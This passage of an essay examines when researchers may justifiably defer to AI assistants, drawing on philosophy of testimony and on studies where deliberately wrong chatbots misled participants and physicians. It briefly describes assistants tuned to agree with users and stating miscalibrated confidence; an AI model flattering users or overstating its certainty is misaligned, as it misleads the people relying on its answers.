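# When a Researcher Is Justified in Deferring to an AI Assistant

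## What it means to defer, and what can justify it

Epistemic deference is believing something because a source says so, rather than assessing the question oneself. People defer to doctors, mechanics, reference books and colleagues, and philosophers who study testimony (what we learn from other people's word) have several accounts of when this is reasonable. Researchers now face the same question about AI assistants, the general-purpose systems they consult or give work to. These assistants are built on language models, which are programs that have learned from a very large body of text to produce text of their own. An assistant will check a calculation, compare two theories or draft a research plan, all in the same fluent prose.

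Suppose an epidemiologist wants to use incomplete case counts to estimate how fast a disease is spreading. She asks an AI assistant whether the proof of a lemma, a small mathematical result that her main argument needs, is correct. She also asks which of two methods is more promising, one that models the delay between infection and report or one that uses traces of the virus in wastewater. Finally, she asks for an outline of the whole problem so that she can plan the coming year. Within a minute, the assistant answers that the proof is correct, the wastewater method is more promising, and the problem has four parts.

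She defers on the lemma if she now believes it because the assistant approved the proof. If she reads the proof line by line and sees that each step follows, her belief rests on the proof and no longer on the assistant's approval. On the methods, suppose she had given the delay model a 60% chance of being the better one, and the assistant's answer brings her down to 50%. She has then weighed the answer as one piece of evidence among others. She might also start on the wastewater method on Monday without believing that it is better, because a trial takes a week and she has to begin somewhere. That is reliance, which means acting on a source's output whether or not one believes it. Reliance can be sensible merely because mistakes would do little harm, whereas deference needs grounds for thinking the answer true. She could also defer without relying, by believing the lemma on the assistant's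 word but holding back the paper until a colleague had read the proof. Most real cases are mixtures, as when she checks the two steps that look odd and trusts the assistant on the other nine.

### Why research cannot do without trust

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that researchers cannot check everything themselves and that trying would make them less rational. His main example is a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. One of them told him that the team had spent about 50 person-years building and improving the equipment and roughly another 50 collecting the data. Five groups then analyzed the data, with one group putting some 60 person-years into about a third of it. The team found 47 events of the kind it was looking for. In such a paper, many authors do not know how a given number was produced, and since all 99 were experimentalists, none could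 have made the changes to theory that the result might call for.

Hardwig argues that person B can have good reasons to believe a claim by having good reasons to believe that person A has good reasons to believe it. B's reasons show only that A knows what A is talking about, and do not bear on the claim itself. Hardwig concludes that a layperson who recognises someone as an expert cannot rationally refuse to defer, except on grounds such as the expert's dishonesty or stake in the outcome. Someone who insisted on judging everything independently would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs.

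Hardwig's account is hard to apply to an assistant. He requires that a chain of appeals to authority end with someone who possesses the evidence. In the physics case it does, though the evidence is spread among many people. When an assistant approves the epidemiologist's lemma, possibly no person has ever gone through the proof, and philosophers dispute whether an AI system can hold reasons or even testify. Hardwig also defines an expert by sustained inquiry into a subject, deliberately leaving out whether the expert's views are true. An assistant that answers in a minute fits that definition badly. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, instead defines an expert as someone with a substantial stock of true beliefs in a field, more than most people have, and the skill to reach true answers to new questions in it. If we set aside whether an assistant has beliefs, it could meet Goldman's standard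 by getting enough answers right. His definition is more useful here because a researcher can investigate whether an assistant meets it.

### Trust by default, or trust for reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main views about how much a listener needs to know about a speaker before believing them. Reductionists hold that a listener needs positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and that these reasons must not themselves rest ultimately on testimony. Anti-reductionists (the encyclopedia calls them non-reductionists) hold that we may believe what people tell us unless we have a defeater, meaning information that removes the justification for trusting a source on a particular question. Reductionists accept defeaters too, but the two camps disagree about whether a listener may believe a source without evidence for or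 against its reliability.

Reductionism has trouble with a traveller who asks a stranger the way to the hotel. She seems justified in believing the answer, though she knows almost nothing about the stranger. Small children also seem justified in believing their parents, though they have had no chance to test their parents' reliability. Anti-reductionism has trouble with the anonymous blogger, and with an example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey in which aliens drop a notebook, apparently in English, reporting that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The reader has no evidence against the report, but believing it looks foolish because she has no idea whether aliens tell the truth or whether their words mean what ours do.

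A first encounter with an assistant is more like the notebook than the stranger in the street. One classic defence of default trust, which goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, is that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and have some sense of when not to trust a speaker. It isn't obvious that either part of this defence applies to a language model. So it seems right to hold a researcher to the modest form of reductionism, which asks for reasons to trust this source on this sort of question, and she can often provide them. Anti-reductionists need not object much, because their own rule about defeaters has much the same effect. In Goldman's example, a man describes the passing cars to you while your eyes are closed, and you may well be justified in believing him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. Similarly, a researcher may well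 be justified in believing an assistant's summary of an experiment's results until she finds in the log that the experiment never ran.

### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other when she cannot use her own opinions to decide. The epidemiologist is close to a novice in wastewater chemistry, and she may find that the assistant and a colleague disagree about it. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use: the arguments each expert offers, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who assess experts, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

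An expert's argument can help a novice directly, if she can see that its premises are true and support the conclusion. Goldman thinks this is rare, because much of what experts say is esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot determine its truth. The argument can also help indirectly. If one expert rebuts every objection and the other leaves several standing, the novice may infer that the first knows more, even if she cannot judge any of the rebuttals. With an assistant, the direct route is often easier than with a human expert, because a researcher can ask for a proof in ever smaller steps until she follows all of them, though by then she is no longer deferring. The indirect route is much less reliable, because an assistant is quick and smooth even when it is wrong. Goldman was already wary of these qualities in human experts, since well-coached witnesses can put them on. *Distilling Expert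 Judgment at Scale* (2026) contrasts a novice, who might judge an AI's medical answer by its tone or length, with a clinician, who looks at whether it gets the urgency right and separates established protocols from contested ones. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) tentatively suggests that human-sounding language in the step-by-step reasoning many assistants display encourages users to rely on the text instead of verifying the facts. If so, displaying reasoning can raise trust without giving any better ground for it.

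Agreement by other experts looks like safety in numbers, and Goldman shows with a little probability why it may not be. Let H be a hypothesis and let X(H) mean that expert X believes it. Learning X's opinion should multiply the odds on H by

P(X(H) | H) / P(X(H) | not H).

Learning that Y agrees should multiply them again, by

P(Y(H) | X(H) and H) / P(Y(H) | X(H) and not H).

If Y is a disciple who believes whatever X believes, the numerator and denominator of the second fraction are both 1, and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true whenever Y is as likely to go along with X when X is wrong as when X is right. Suppose, for illustration, that each expert accepts H 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Starting from even odds, one expert's endorsement raises the probability of H to 80%, and an independent second endorsement raises it to about 94%. If instead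 the second expert agrees with the first 95% of the time when the first is right and 85% of the time when the first is wrong, the probability only reaches about 82%.

Asking a second assistant may be close to that last case, since developers train their models on much the same text. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), language models and human specialists answered questions about papers on whether microbes cause cancer. The models agreed with one another more than with the specialists, and more than the specialists agreed among themselves. Some of the models' agreement may come from their being right together, since two of them also agreed closely with the expert consensus on the multiple-choice questions. The study had only three experts per paper. A researcher would also want to know how often the models agree when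 they are wrong, which these comparisons don't measure.

Goldman's appraisals are ratings and credentials, such as a degree or a professional licence. For an assistant, the closest equivalents are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and evaluations published by its developer or outsiders. Hardwig remarks that checking one expert by asking others extends our dependence and does not end it. The same applies here, so it matters who did the appraising. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) followed a team that asked experts in teaching to rate a chatbot's answers. The experts had to read each whole conversation, decide which criteria applied, give a rating and justify it, which soon proved too tedious. The developers thought they had by then a fair sense of how the experts would apply the criteria, and they also used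 a language model to give ratings at scale. This was one team, and it had drawn up its criteria with the experts, but a score with "expert" in its description can reflect little expert judgment.

Goldman says that interests and biases are often the easiest thing for a novice to find out about. He cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. An assistant earns no fee, but its developer has products to sell, which matters if the question concerns them. A more everyday bias comes from training, because developers tune assistants partly on people's ratings of answers, and people like to hear that they are right. An epidemiologist who asks "isn't the wastewater method better?" is therefore pushing the assistant towards agreeing with her. She can check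 for this by asking the same question in a fresh session with the opposite preference showing and seeing whether the verdict flips, which is hard to do with a human expert. This test will not catch a bias common to a whole field, which an assistant that learned from the field's literature will probably have picked up. Goldman thought this kind of bias the most serious because corroboration from other experts cannot expose it.

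Goldman thinks the track record may be the best evidence of all. A novice can score one, he argues, because a question that is out of her reach at one time can be easy at another. Few people alive in 2000 could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see. Someone who repeatedly gets such questions right in advance must have some special way of knowing, particularly when there are many possible answers and lucky guesses are unlikely. This evidence is unusually easy to gather for assistants. Goldman notes that a juror has no chance to look into an expert witness's past, but the epidemiologist can put fifty settled questions from her own field to the assistant in a morning and count the errors. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, also rests the case for treating some AI systems as authorities on demonstrated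 reliability, though he would have users weigh an authority's output with their own reasons rather than replace those reasons with it.

Such a record has limits. The settled answers may have been in the text the model learned from, which would make its score too high. A new version of the assistant may differ from the one she tested. And some questions never become easy to settle. If she follows the advice and builds her project on wastewater, perhaps nobody will run the delay model for comparison, so no one will find out whether the advice was good.

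*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to Goldman, challenges his whole list of criteria. It argues that using them in any depth takes expertise, so novices who try will not reliably reach better justified judgments. A researcher is better placed than a juror because she knows what a good argument in her own field looks like. The objection has more force when she asks about a neighboring field, where she is most tempted to rely on an assistant.

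### Conclusions and framings

All five kinds of evidence concern answers, but the epidemiologist was not quite asking for an answer in her third request. The outline divided her problem into reporting delays, too little testing, differences between regions, and noise in the counts. All four are real, and she could verify every sentence. But people also change their behaviour when they hear the case numbers, and the outline leaves this out. If she plans her year around its four parts, she may never ask about it. Accepting a conclusion means taking someone else's answer to a question one already has, while adopting a framing means taking their question too, along with their categories, the options they considered and their view of what counts as evidence. A bad framing may contain no false statements, so checking each statement may not reveal the problem, and a researcher can adopt the framing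 without noticing that she has trusted anybody.

Whether deference is justified in a given case then turns on four questions.

1. What track record does the assistant have, and who scored it?
2. Does that record cover this kind of question? Success at checking proofs says little about skill at picking methods.
3. What would checking cost? Hardwig observes that scientists repeat each other's experiments only when the experiment is important and something about it seems fishy. An assistant that makes a check cheaper changes that calculation.
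4. Is the researcher accepting a conclusion or adopting a framing?

A good answer to one of these can make up for a poor answer to another. If a check takes a minute, the track record hardly matters. The hard cases are those where checking takes a lot of work and there is little track record, because she may then be tempted to accept fluent prose in place of both.

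## Should the assistant's judgment replace your own reasons or be added to them?

Suppose the epidemiologist has tested the assistant on settled questions and found that it chooses between methods better than she does. She had given the delay model a 60% chance of being the better one, and the assistant now gives the wastewater method 80%. She might weigh this together with her own reasons and end up somewhere in between. Philosophers call this the total evidence view. The rival view, preemption, is that an authority's judgment should replace one's own reasons on the question. On that view she should also give the wastewater method 80%.

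### The track-record argument

Linda Zagzebski defended preemption in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), adapting Joseph Raz's account of political authority. An epistemic authority is a source in a substantially better position than you to get a certain kind of question right. According to *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski 2014), an authority's belief gives you a reason to believe the same thing, and that reason replaces your other reasons on the matter. You needn't forget those other reasons, but you stop using them to settle the question. Baril's review of *Epistemic Authority* adds that if the authority had believed the opposite, you would have had the same reason to believe the opposite. Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, so her theory leaves room for an AI assistant that is reliable enough.

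Her main argument comes from Raz. Someone has to decide whether to sell some shares, and all he knows about his adviser is that she gets such decisions right more often than he does. If he always follows her, he will be wrong as often as she is. If he gives his own opinion enough weight to overrule her sometimes, he will be wrong at his own higher rate in those cases. Suppose an assistant answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a researcher answers 70% correctly, and their errors are unrelated. If the researcher sides with herself in a quarter of their disagreements, chosen without any special insight, she will be right 85% of the time instead of the 90% she would get by always deferring.

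Keren (2014), in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, accepts preemption but thinks this argument fails to establish it. One problem is that someone can be more reliable than you and still not reliable enough to believe. Ignorant Al may know that sophomore Sue is slightly more reliable than he is on some question, but if she is still very likely to be wrong, he isn't justified in believing what she says. Zagzebski grants this. Similarly, a researcher whose guesses are right half the time gains little from an assistant that is right 55% of the time, except perhaps a way to break a tie when she has to act.

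Keren's other objection is that the share owner can only sell or not sell, whereas someone forming a belief can also suspend judgment. An expert is more likely to be wrong when you disagree with her than when you agree, so by suspending judgment in some of the disagreements, you can end up with fewer false beliefs than she has. Zagzebski replies that the authority can suspend judgment too, and that you should follow her when she does. She adds that how often to suspend judgment depends on how much you care about avoiding false beliefs compared with gaining true ones. That seems right, so the track-record argument works only for someone who has already decided how bad a mistake would be.

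### Objections to replacing your reasons

Jäger (2016), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, argues that preemption gives its strangest results when the layperson and the authority already agree, perhaps for the same reasons. Suppose the epidemiologist proves her lemma, understands the proof, and then asks the assistant, which approves it. Preemption seems to require her to stop believing the lemma because of her proof and to believe it because the assistant approved. Merely asking for confirmation would then leave her understanding less than before. Katherine Dormandy similarly objects that a person who has good reasons for a belief, but no longer bases the belief on them, is worse justified in holding it. Dormandy would let people base a belief on both the authority's word and their own good reasons.

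Jennifer Lackey worries more about cases in which the authority is wrong. If a physician tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of your life, you should conclude that something has gone wrong with the physician. But if the physician's word has replaced all your reasons on the subject, you seem to have nothing left to reject it with. Lackey (2021), in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, makes the same point with experts who abuse their position, such as a doctor who assures a patient that an abusive procedure is standard practice. She thinks experts are better treated as advisers than as authorities, and Lackey (2016), in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, concludes that we should neither always add an authority's reasons to our own nor always replace ours with them.

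Zagzebski responds to the case of the pills by saying that the patient can withdraw her judgment that the physician is an authority. Grundmann (2021) defends preemption in *Preemptive Authority* but rejects this answer. He argues that if the physician's word deprives the patient's medical reasons of all weight, she cannot use those reasons to dismiss the physician. His own answer starts from a different explanation of why an authority's word would replace one's own reasons.

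### Preemption as a kind of defeat

If some widgets look red to you and a trustworthy colleague says that a red lamp is shining on them, their looking red no longer supports your belief that they are red. Philosophers call the colleague's report an undercutting defeater because it breaks the link between the evidence and the conclusion without supporting the opposite conclusion. Constantin and Grundmann, in a paper also called *Epistemic Authority*, argue that an authority's belief undercuts a layperson's evidence in the same way, because learning what the authority believes gives her reason to think that a better judge has already weighed all of that evidence.

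Grundmann argues that a layperson who adds her own evidence to an expert's judgment counts that evidence twice. Her confidence will then differ at least slightly from the expert's. But the expert has already taken her evidence into account and is better at weighing it, so she has good reason to think that the expert's level of confidence was right and that her departure from it is a mistake.

Grundmann then limits the view. An authority's judgment replaces your reasons only if you have no reason to believe

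- that you hold evidence in the field which the expert lacks,
- that the expert relied on something outside her field, or
- that the evidence allows more than one equally reasonable answer.

Reasons from outside the field also still count. The patient with the pills can ask what other physicians think, which takes no medical knowledge. But Grundmann accepts that a layperson sometimes has to believe what strikes her as absurd. For example, a student in his first logic course may think an argument is clearly invalid, while his instructor, in a hurry, tells him it is valid. Grundmann thinks he should believe her, and that seems right.

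The student's case is easy because he is a beginner. In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Hexsel defends preemption only where a layperson with sparse knowledge faces someone with extensive knowledge and skill. He also answers Lackey's case of the abusive doctor. Even without medical knowledge, the patient can reason that the doctor would call the procedure standard whether or not it was, so his claim is no evidence that it is. Similarly, if an assistant approves nearly every proof it is shown, correct or not, its approval is little evidence that a proof is correct.

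Lackey has suggested that a layperson could adopt all of an expert's opinions except where she is sure that the expert is wrong. Hexsel, following Grundmann, replies that laypeople are often sure and mistaken, and often sure because they know so little. This is a good reply about laypeople, but a researcher in her own field can check how often she is right when she is sure. Suppose she is right on 70 of 100 questions overall, but on 20 of them she has done the work herself and is right 98% of the time. If she can tell which 20 these are, she should keep her own answers there and follow the assistant, which is right 90% of the time, on the other 80. She would then be right 91.6% of the time, compared with 90% if she always followed the assistant. Raz's share owner couldn't identify such questions because he knew only who did better on average.

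### Lange's rule for AI

Lange thinks three of the objections to preemption grow stronger when the authority is an AI system. First, an authority may have missed something you know. An AI system's impressive record and hidden workings can lead users to assume that it has already considered everything they know, so they drop their own reasons more readily than they would for a human expert. Second, preemption can trap people among authorities who don't deserve their trust. Untrustworthy human experts reveal themselves by hesitating, contradicting themselves or breaking their field's rules, and Lange thinks AI systems lack such signs. Third, people who give up their own reasons may get none in return. A doctor who adopts an AI's diagnosis may not know which features of the case it weighed most heavily.

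These points fit a program that gives a bare diagnosis better than they fit an assistant. An assistant will give reasons on request, though not always the ones that produced its answer, and a researcher can ask the same question twice and look for contradictions. Lange himself notes that language models may change their answers to a multiple-choice question when someone reorders the options, a sign of failure that anyone can test for. Of these points, the worry that users will assume too much applies best to assistants, because nothing in a fluent answer shows what the assistant left out. But a defender of preemption can fairly reply that this is a worry about people trusting too much, which she never recommended.

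Lange concludes that a user should defer by default to an AI system with a well-established advantage, unless one of four defeaters holds:

1. The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
2. There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
3. A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

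He expects few current systems to meet the standard for default deference, though some narrow medical-imaging systems come close. He also hopes that watching for defeaters will keep experts skilled enough to catch mistakes.

The first defeater is harder to apply than it looks. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) separates expertise, which covers a broad field, from authority, which depends on how well founded the expert's belief on a particular question is. An assistant may do well on epidemiology in general but badly on estimating delays from incomplete reports, and a score for the whole field would hide this.

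Lange presents his rule as a total evidence view, but it looks much like the qualified preemption that Grundmann defends. Lange's fourth defeater is Grundmann's condition about evidence that the expert lacks, and his first resembles Grundmann's condition about experts who stray outside their field. Grundmann also lets a layperson use the disagreement of other experts, and any preemptionist will stop treating a source as an authority if it keeps making mistakes. Grundmann asks for less deference than Lange in one respect, because he makes an exception for questions with more than one reasonable answer and Lange does not. "Which method is more promising?" may well be such a question.

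The two could still differ when none of the defeaters holds, where Lange's rule tells the user to defer. If deferring means adopting the system's answer along with its confidence, the rule amounts to qualified preemption. If it means giving the answer great weight, the user's own opinion still counts for something, which is closer to Lange's talk of integrating the output with one's own reasoning. *The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism* objects that some qualified versions of preemption cannot explain how a layperson could rationally go on disagreeing with an authority, and Lange's rule faces the same objection on the first reading. How much the choice between the readings matters depends on what a weaker opinion can add to a stronger one.

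### What a weaker opinion adds

The assistant is again right 90% of the time, and the researcher 70% of the time, on yes-or-no questions. She writes down her answer before she sees the assistant's. In the first column below, their errors are independent, so she is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the assistant is wrong. In the second, they tend to make the same mistakes, and both are wrong on 8 questions in 100.

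| Out of 100 questions | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 63 | 68 |
| Only the assistant right | 27 | 22 |
| Only the researcher right | 7 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 8 |
| They agree | 66 | 76 |
| Shared answer wrong when they agree | 4.5% | 10.5% |
| They disagree | 34 | 24 |
| Assistant wrong when they disagree | 20.6% | 8.3% |

If the researcher's errors and the assistant's are independent, the assistant is right about 79% of the time when they disagree, so she should still go with its answer. Always following it makes her right 90% of the time, and giving weight to her own opinion can't improve on that unless she knows something more about the particular question. To this extent, the track-record argument is right.

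Her own opinion changes how confident she should be. If she adopts the assistant's answer and ignores her own, she will be 90% confident every time. If she takes her own answer into account, she will be about 95% confident when they agree and 79% confident when they disagree, which matches how often the assistant's answer is right in each case. Preemption and the total evidence view therefore lead to different levels of confidence, though seldom to different answers. If she followed Keren's advice and suspended judgment in every disagreement, she would avoid 7 false beliefs but miss 27 true ones, so the advice is worthwhile only if a false belief is about four times as bad as a true one is good.

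She can also use the disagreements to decide which answers to check. If she checks all 34 and a check always reveals the truth, she will catch 7 of the assistant's 10 errors and be right 97% of the time. Checking 34 questions at random would catch three or four errors.

Grundmann's argument about double counting doesn't account for this. He is right that the assistant has already weighed her evidence, but it may have weighed it badly this time, and a second judge with independent errors can reveal that even if she is less reliable. He could reply that her verdict is new evidence, because the assistant never had the fact that a fairly reliable person reached that conclusion. His first condition would then stop the assistant's answer from replacing her verdict. That reply seems fair, but it makes his view almost the same as the total evidence view. For a real novice, the two views coincide.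 If the researcher is right only 50% of the time, the assistant is wrong 10% of the time whether she agrees with it or not, so she might as well ignore her own opinion.

### Why to form a view first

With shared errors, both parties are as accurate as before, but disagreement is no longer a sign that the assistant is wrong. When they disagree, the assistant is wrong 8.3% of the time, slightly less often than when they agree. If the researcher checks all 24 disagreements, she will find 2 of the assistant's errors and miss the 8 that she shares. The turning point is 7.5 shared errors per 100 questions, where the assistant is equally likely to be right whether or not they agree.

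If the epidemiologist reads the assistant's confident case for the wastewater method before forming her own view, she will tend to share its errors, and her agreement will add as little as that of Goldman's disciple. A view she forms beforehand is therefore worth more as a check on the assistant, even if one formed afterwards would be right more often. She can get most of the benefit by writing a single line in a notebook, such as "delay model, 60%", before she asks. This won't help with errors that she and the assistant both picked up from the same literature. To catch those, she needs another kind of check, such as running both methods on an outbreak whose true size is known.

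### Deference in symbols

Several philosophers have tried to state exactly what it is to treat someone's probabilities as a guide to one's own. Adam Elga, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), gives a simple principle for treating someone as an expert. Write P for your probabilities and E for the expert's. Then for a claim H,

P(H | E(H) = x) = x.

If you learn that the expert gives H a probability of x, you should give it x as well. The epidemiologist who treats the assistant this way moves to 80% for the wastewater method, wherever she started. The principle is close to preemption, and it fails in the same kind of case. Suppose this morning's forecast gave an 80% chance of rain today. If it is now late evening and still dry, you shouldn't believe the chance is 80%.

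Ned Hall, in *Two Mistakes about Credence and Chance* (2004), separates two reasons for deferring. A database expert has more information than you. An analyst expert is better at judging what a body of evidence supports, though she may have less of it than you do. Elga's principle suits a database expert who knows everything relevant that you know and more besides. For an analyst expert, let X be your extra evidence. The rule becomes

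P(H | X and E(H | X) = x) = x,

where E(H | X) is the probability that the expert gives to H once she takes X into account. In practice, you supply your extra evidence and then ask again.

This is useful for Lange's fourth defeater. The epidemiologist may have unpublished data showing that a local laboratory changed its sampling method in March. The assistant has read far more than she has, but it hasn't seen those data. Instead of ignoring them or trusting her own sense of how much they matter, she can give them to the assistant, as Lange also suggests, and defer to the new answer if the assistant has a good record of judging evidence that people give it. She should supply the data without her conclusion, to avoid inviting agreement. But some of what she knows, such as a feeling that one hospital's figures are never quite right, may be hard to put into words.

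Kevin Dorst and colleagues, in *Deference Done Better* (2021), raise a problem for principles like Elga's. Many experts are modest, meaning that they are not certain that their own opinions are the ones to defer to. Suppose you learn all of a modest expert's probabilities, and let H be the claim that these are the right ones for an expert to have. Treating her as an expert commits you to being certain of H, while her own probability for H is below 1, so the principle tells you to be certain and uncertain at once. They propose a weaker condition. In its simplest form, for every threshold t,

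P(H | E(H) ≥ t) ≥ t.

If you learn that the expert's probability for a claim is at least 80%, yours should be at least 80% too, though it need not match hers. This condition can be extended from claims to estimates of any quantity, and you provably satisfy the extended version exactly when you would rather make any decision using the expert's opinions than your own.

A better record of right answers is not enough to meet this condition. Suppose the assistant is right 90% of the time but always reports 99% confidence. Learning that its probability is at least 99% should then leave the researcher at 90%, which is below the threshold. If checking the lemma takes a day and an undetected error would waste 20 days, then at 99% the expected loss from skipping the check is a fifth of a day, so skipping looks sensible. At the true 90% the expected loss is two days, so she should check. Her own 70%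 would also have led her to check, so on this decision she does better relying on her own opinion than taking the assistant's 99% at face value, even though the assistant is right more often. The assistant lacks calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove correct. When she puts her fifty settled questions to it, she should record its confidence in each answer as well as whether it was right. If its answers at 99% confidence prove right about 90% of the time, she can treat its 99% as 90% from then on.

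## Experiments in which the assistant was wrong on purpose

Under Lange's rule, a user defers to a good AI system until a defeater turns up, so the rule works only if she notices the defeater. Researchers who skip a check often also assume they would have noticed a mistake. Psychologists can test this assumption by giving people an assistant that is sometimes wrong on purpose and counting how many of its errors they catch.

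### A chatbot that was right half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 participants and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants answered seven short reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants worked alone, while others could ask a chatbot anything during each problem and then enter any answer they liked. Without telling participants, Shaw and Nave randomly set the chatbot to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one on each problem, with a short rationale in both cases.

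In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, participants got 45.8% of the problems right without the chatbot. With it, they got 71.0% right when its answer was correct, a gain of 25 points, and 31.5% when its answer was wrong, a loss of 14 points (the abstract gives 15). Wrong answers from the chatbot therefore reduced the number of problems people got right by nearly a third, even though they opened it on only about half the problems. Averaged over correct and wrong chatbot answers, participants got 51% right, about what they would have scored by copying every answer. Their confidence rose from 65% without the chatbot to 77% with it, a larger increase than in their accuracy, and was not significantly lower among people who had received more wrong answers.

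People quote two figures for how often participants followed the wrong answers, 80% and 73%. Both come from the paper and count only problems where the participant opened the chatbot and it was wrong. The 80% figure, which appears in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, is from the first experiment (79.8%). The 73% figure (73.2%) pools all three experiments, including the conditions with a time limit or with payment and feedback. In the rest of the pooled cases, participants rejected the wrong answer and either got the problem right (19.7%) or still got it wrong (7.1%).

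People gave up a right answer less often than either figure might suggest. Across all problems, including those they answered without opening the chatbot, participants in the first experiment adopted its wrong answer about 42% of the time. Many of them would have made the same mistake alone, since the chatbot gave wrong answers that people are already prone to choose. Comparing them with the participants who worked alone suggests that roughly a third of the adopted errors replaced a right answer.

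In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each question they answered correctly, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among participants without payment or feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones and not just more suspicious.

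| Problems answered correctly | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

However, payment and feedback helped people just as much when they had no chatbot. The paid group still lost 19 points when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 12 points for the unpaid group. The experiment also combined payment with feedback, so we can't tell which of them helped. This matters for research, because a researcher usually has plenty of motive to be right but gets little feedback. The epidemiologist, for example, won't learn the same day whether the wastewater method was the better choice.

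### Saying "I don't know"

Keren's advice to suspend judgment in some disagreements assumes that people who cannot tell whether an answer is right will decline to give one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether they do, in five experiments with 3,132 participants. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which almost always got these questions wrong. The researchers had picked details they expected few people to have described online.

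In one experiment, people without the model declined 44% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 3%. Across the conditions that didn't pay for accuracy, people without the model got 27.5% of the questions right and people with it got 9.2%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average confidence of unpaid participants rose from 30 to 76 on a scale of 0 to 100. People with the model answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have given up correct answers that they knew or would have guessed.

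The scoring probably makes the loss of accuracy look larger than it was. One question asked which vehicle a character called Monica drives. The correct answer was a Toyota, but the researchers also accepted "a car". The model's answer was a Fiat 500. A participant who guessed "a car" would therefore be marked correct, while one who copied the model's more specific answer presumably would not.

Financial incentives helped a little. In some conditions, participants won ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. When every question came with a reminder of these stakes, people with the model declined 8% of the questions instead of 2%, and got 16% right instead of 11%. They also asked for advice less often. People without the model, given the same incentives, declined 41% and got 27% right. The results were similar when the advice appeared automatically.

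Marcoccia and colleagues argue that, since the advice was usually wrong, following it cannot have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But the participants didn't know that. They had no feedback, and many had probably found chatbots reliable on other questions about films. Some may have had fairly good reasons to believe the answers, but they didn't know how well chatbots did on this kind of question. Three newer models that the researchers tried often got the other questions right, but all three failed on Monica's vehicle, so nobody could have predicted that failure from a good record on films in general.

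### Physicians in their own field

Neither set of experiments asked people about their own work. Experiments with physicians suggest that specialists catch more errors but still miss many. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, 12 of which were deliberately wrong, out of 40. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The same paper mentions a study in which people wrote all the advice but the experimenters labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label, so some of the effect is probably due to a general tendency to follow advice.

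Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied a more typical assistant, which made its own mistakes. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 exam-style questions, first alone. They then read the assistant's answer and the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

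In 48 cases, the physician had the right answer and the assistant had a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these cases. They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the passages supported the assistant's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they judged that at least one did. These numbers are small, and physicians who already doubted their own answers may have been quicker to see support in the passages.

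The physicians made more errors by trusting the assistant too little than by trusting it too much. In 171 cases the physician was wrong and the assistant was right, and in 61 of those the physician did not adopt its answer. These counts imply that the assistant was right about 87.5% of the time, so a physician who always adopted its answer would have beaten the 82.6% that the physicians achieved. There were 75 cases where the physician saw no support in the passages and exactly one of the two was right, and in 50 of them it was the assistant. Chanda and colleagues consider it more dangerous to abandon a right answer than to keep a wrong one, but a wrong diagnosis is no better for the patient when it was the physician's own idea. On these questions, the physicians would have done better by following Zagzebski's track-record argument than by relying on their own reading of the evidence, but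 they had no way to know this because nobody told them how often the assistant was right.

### When an explanation helps

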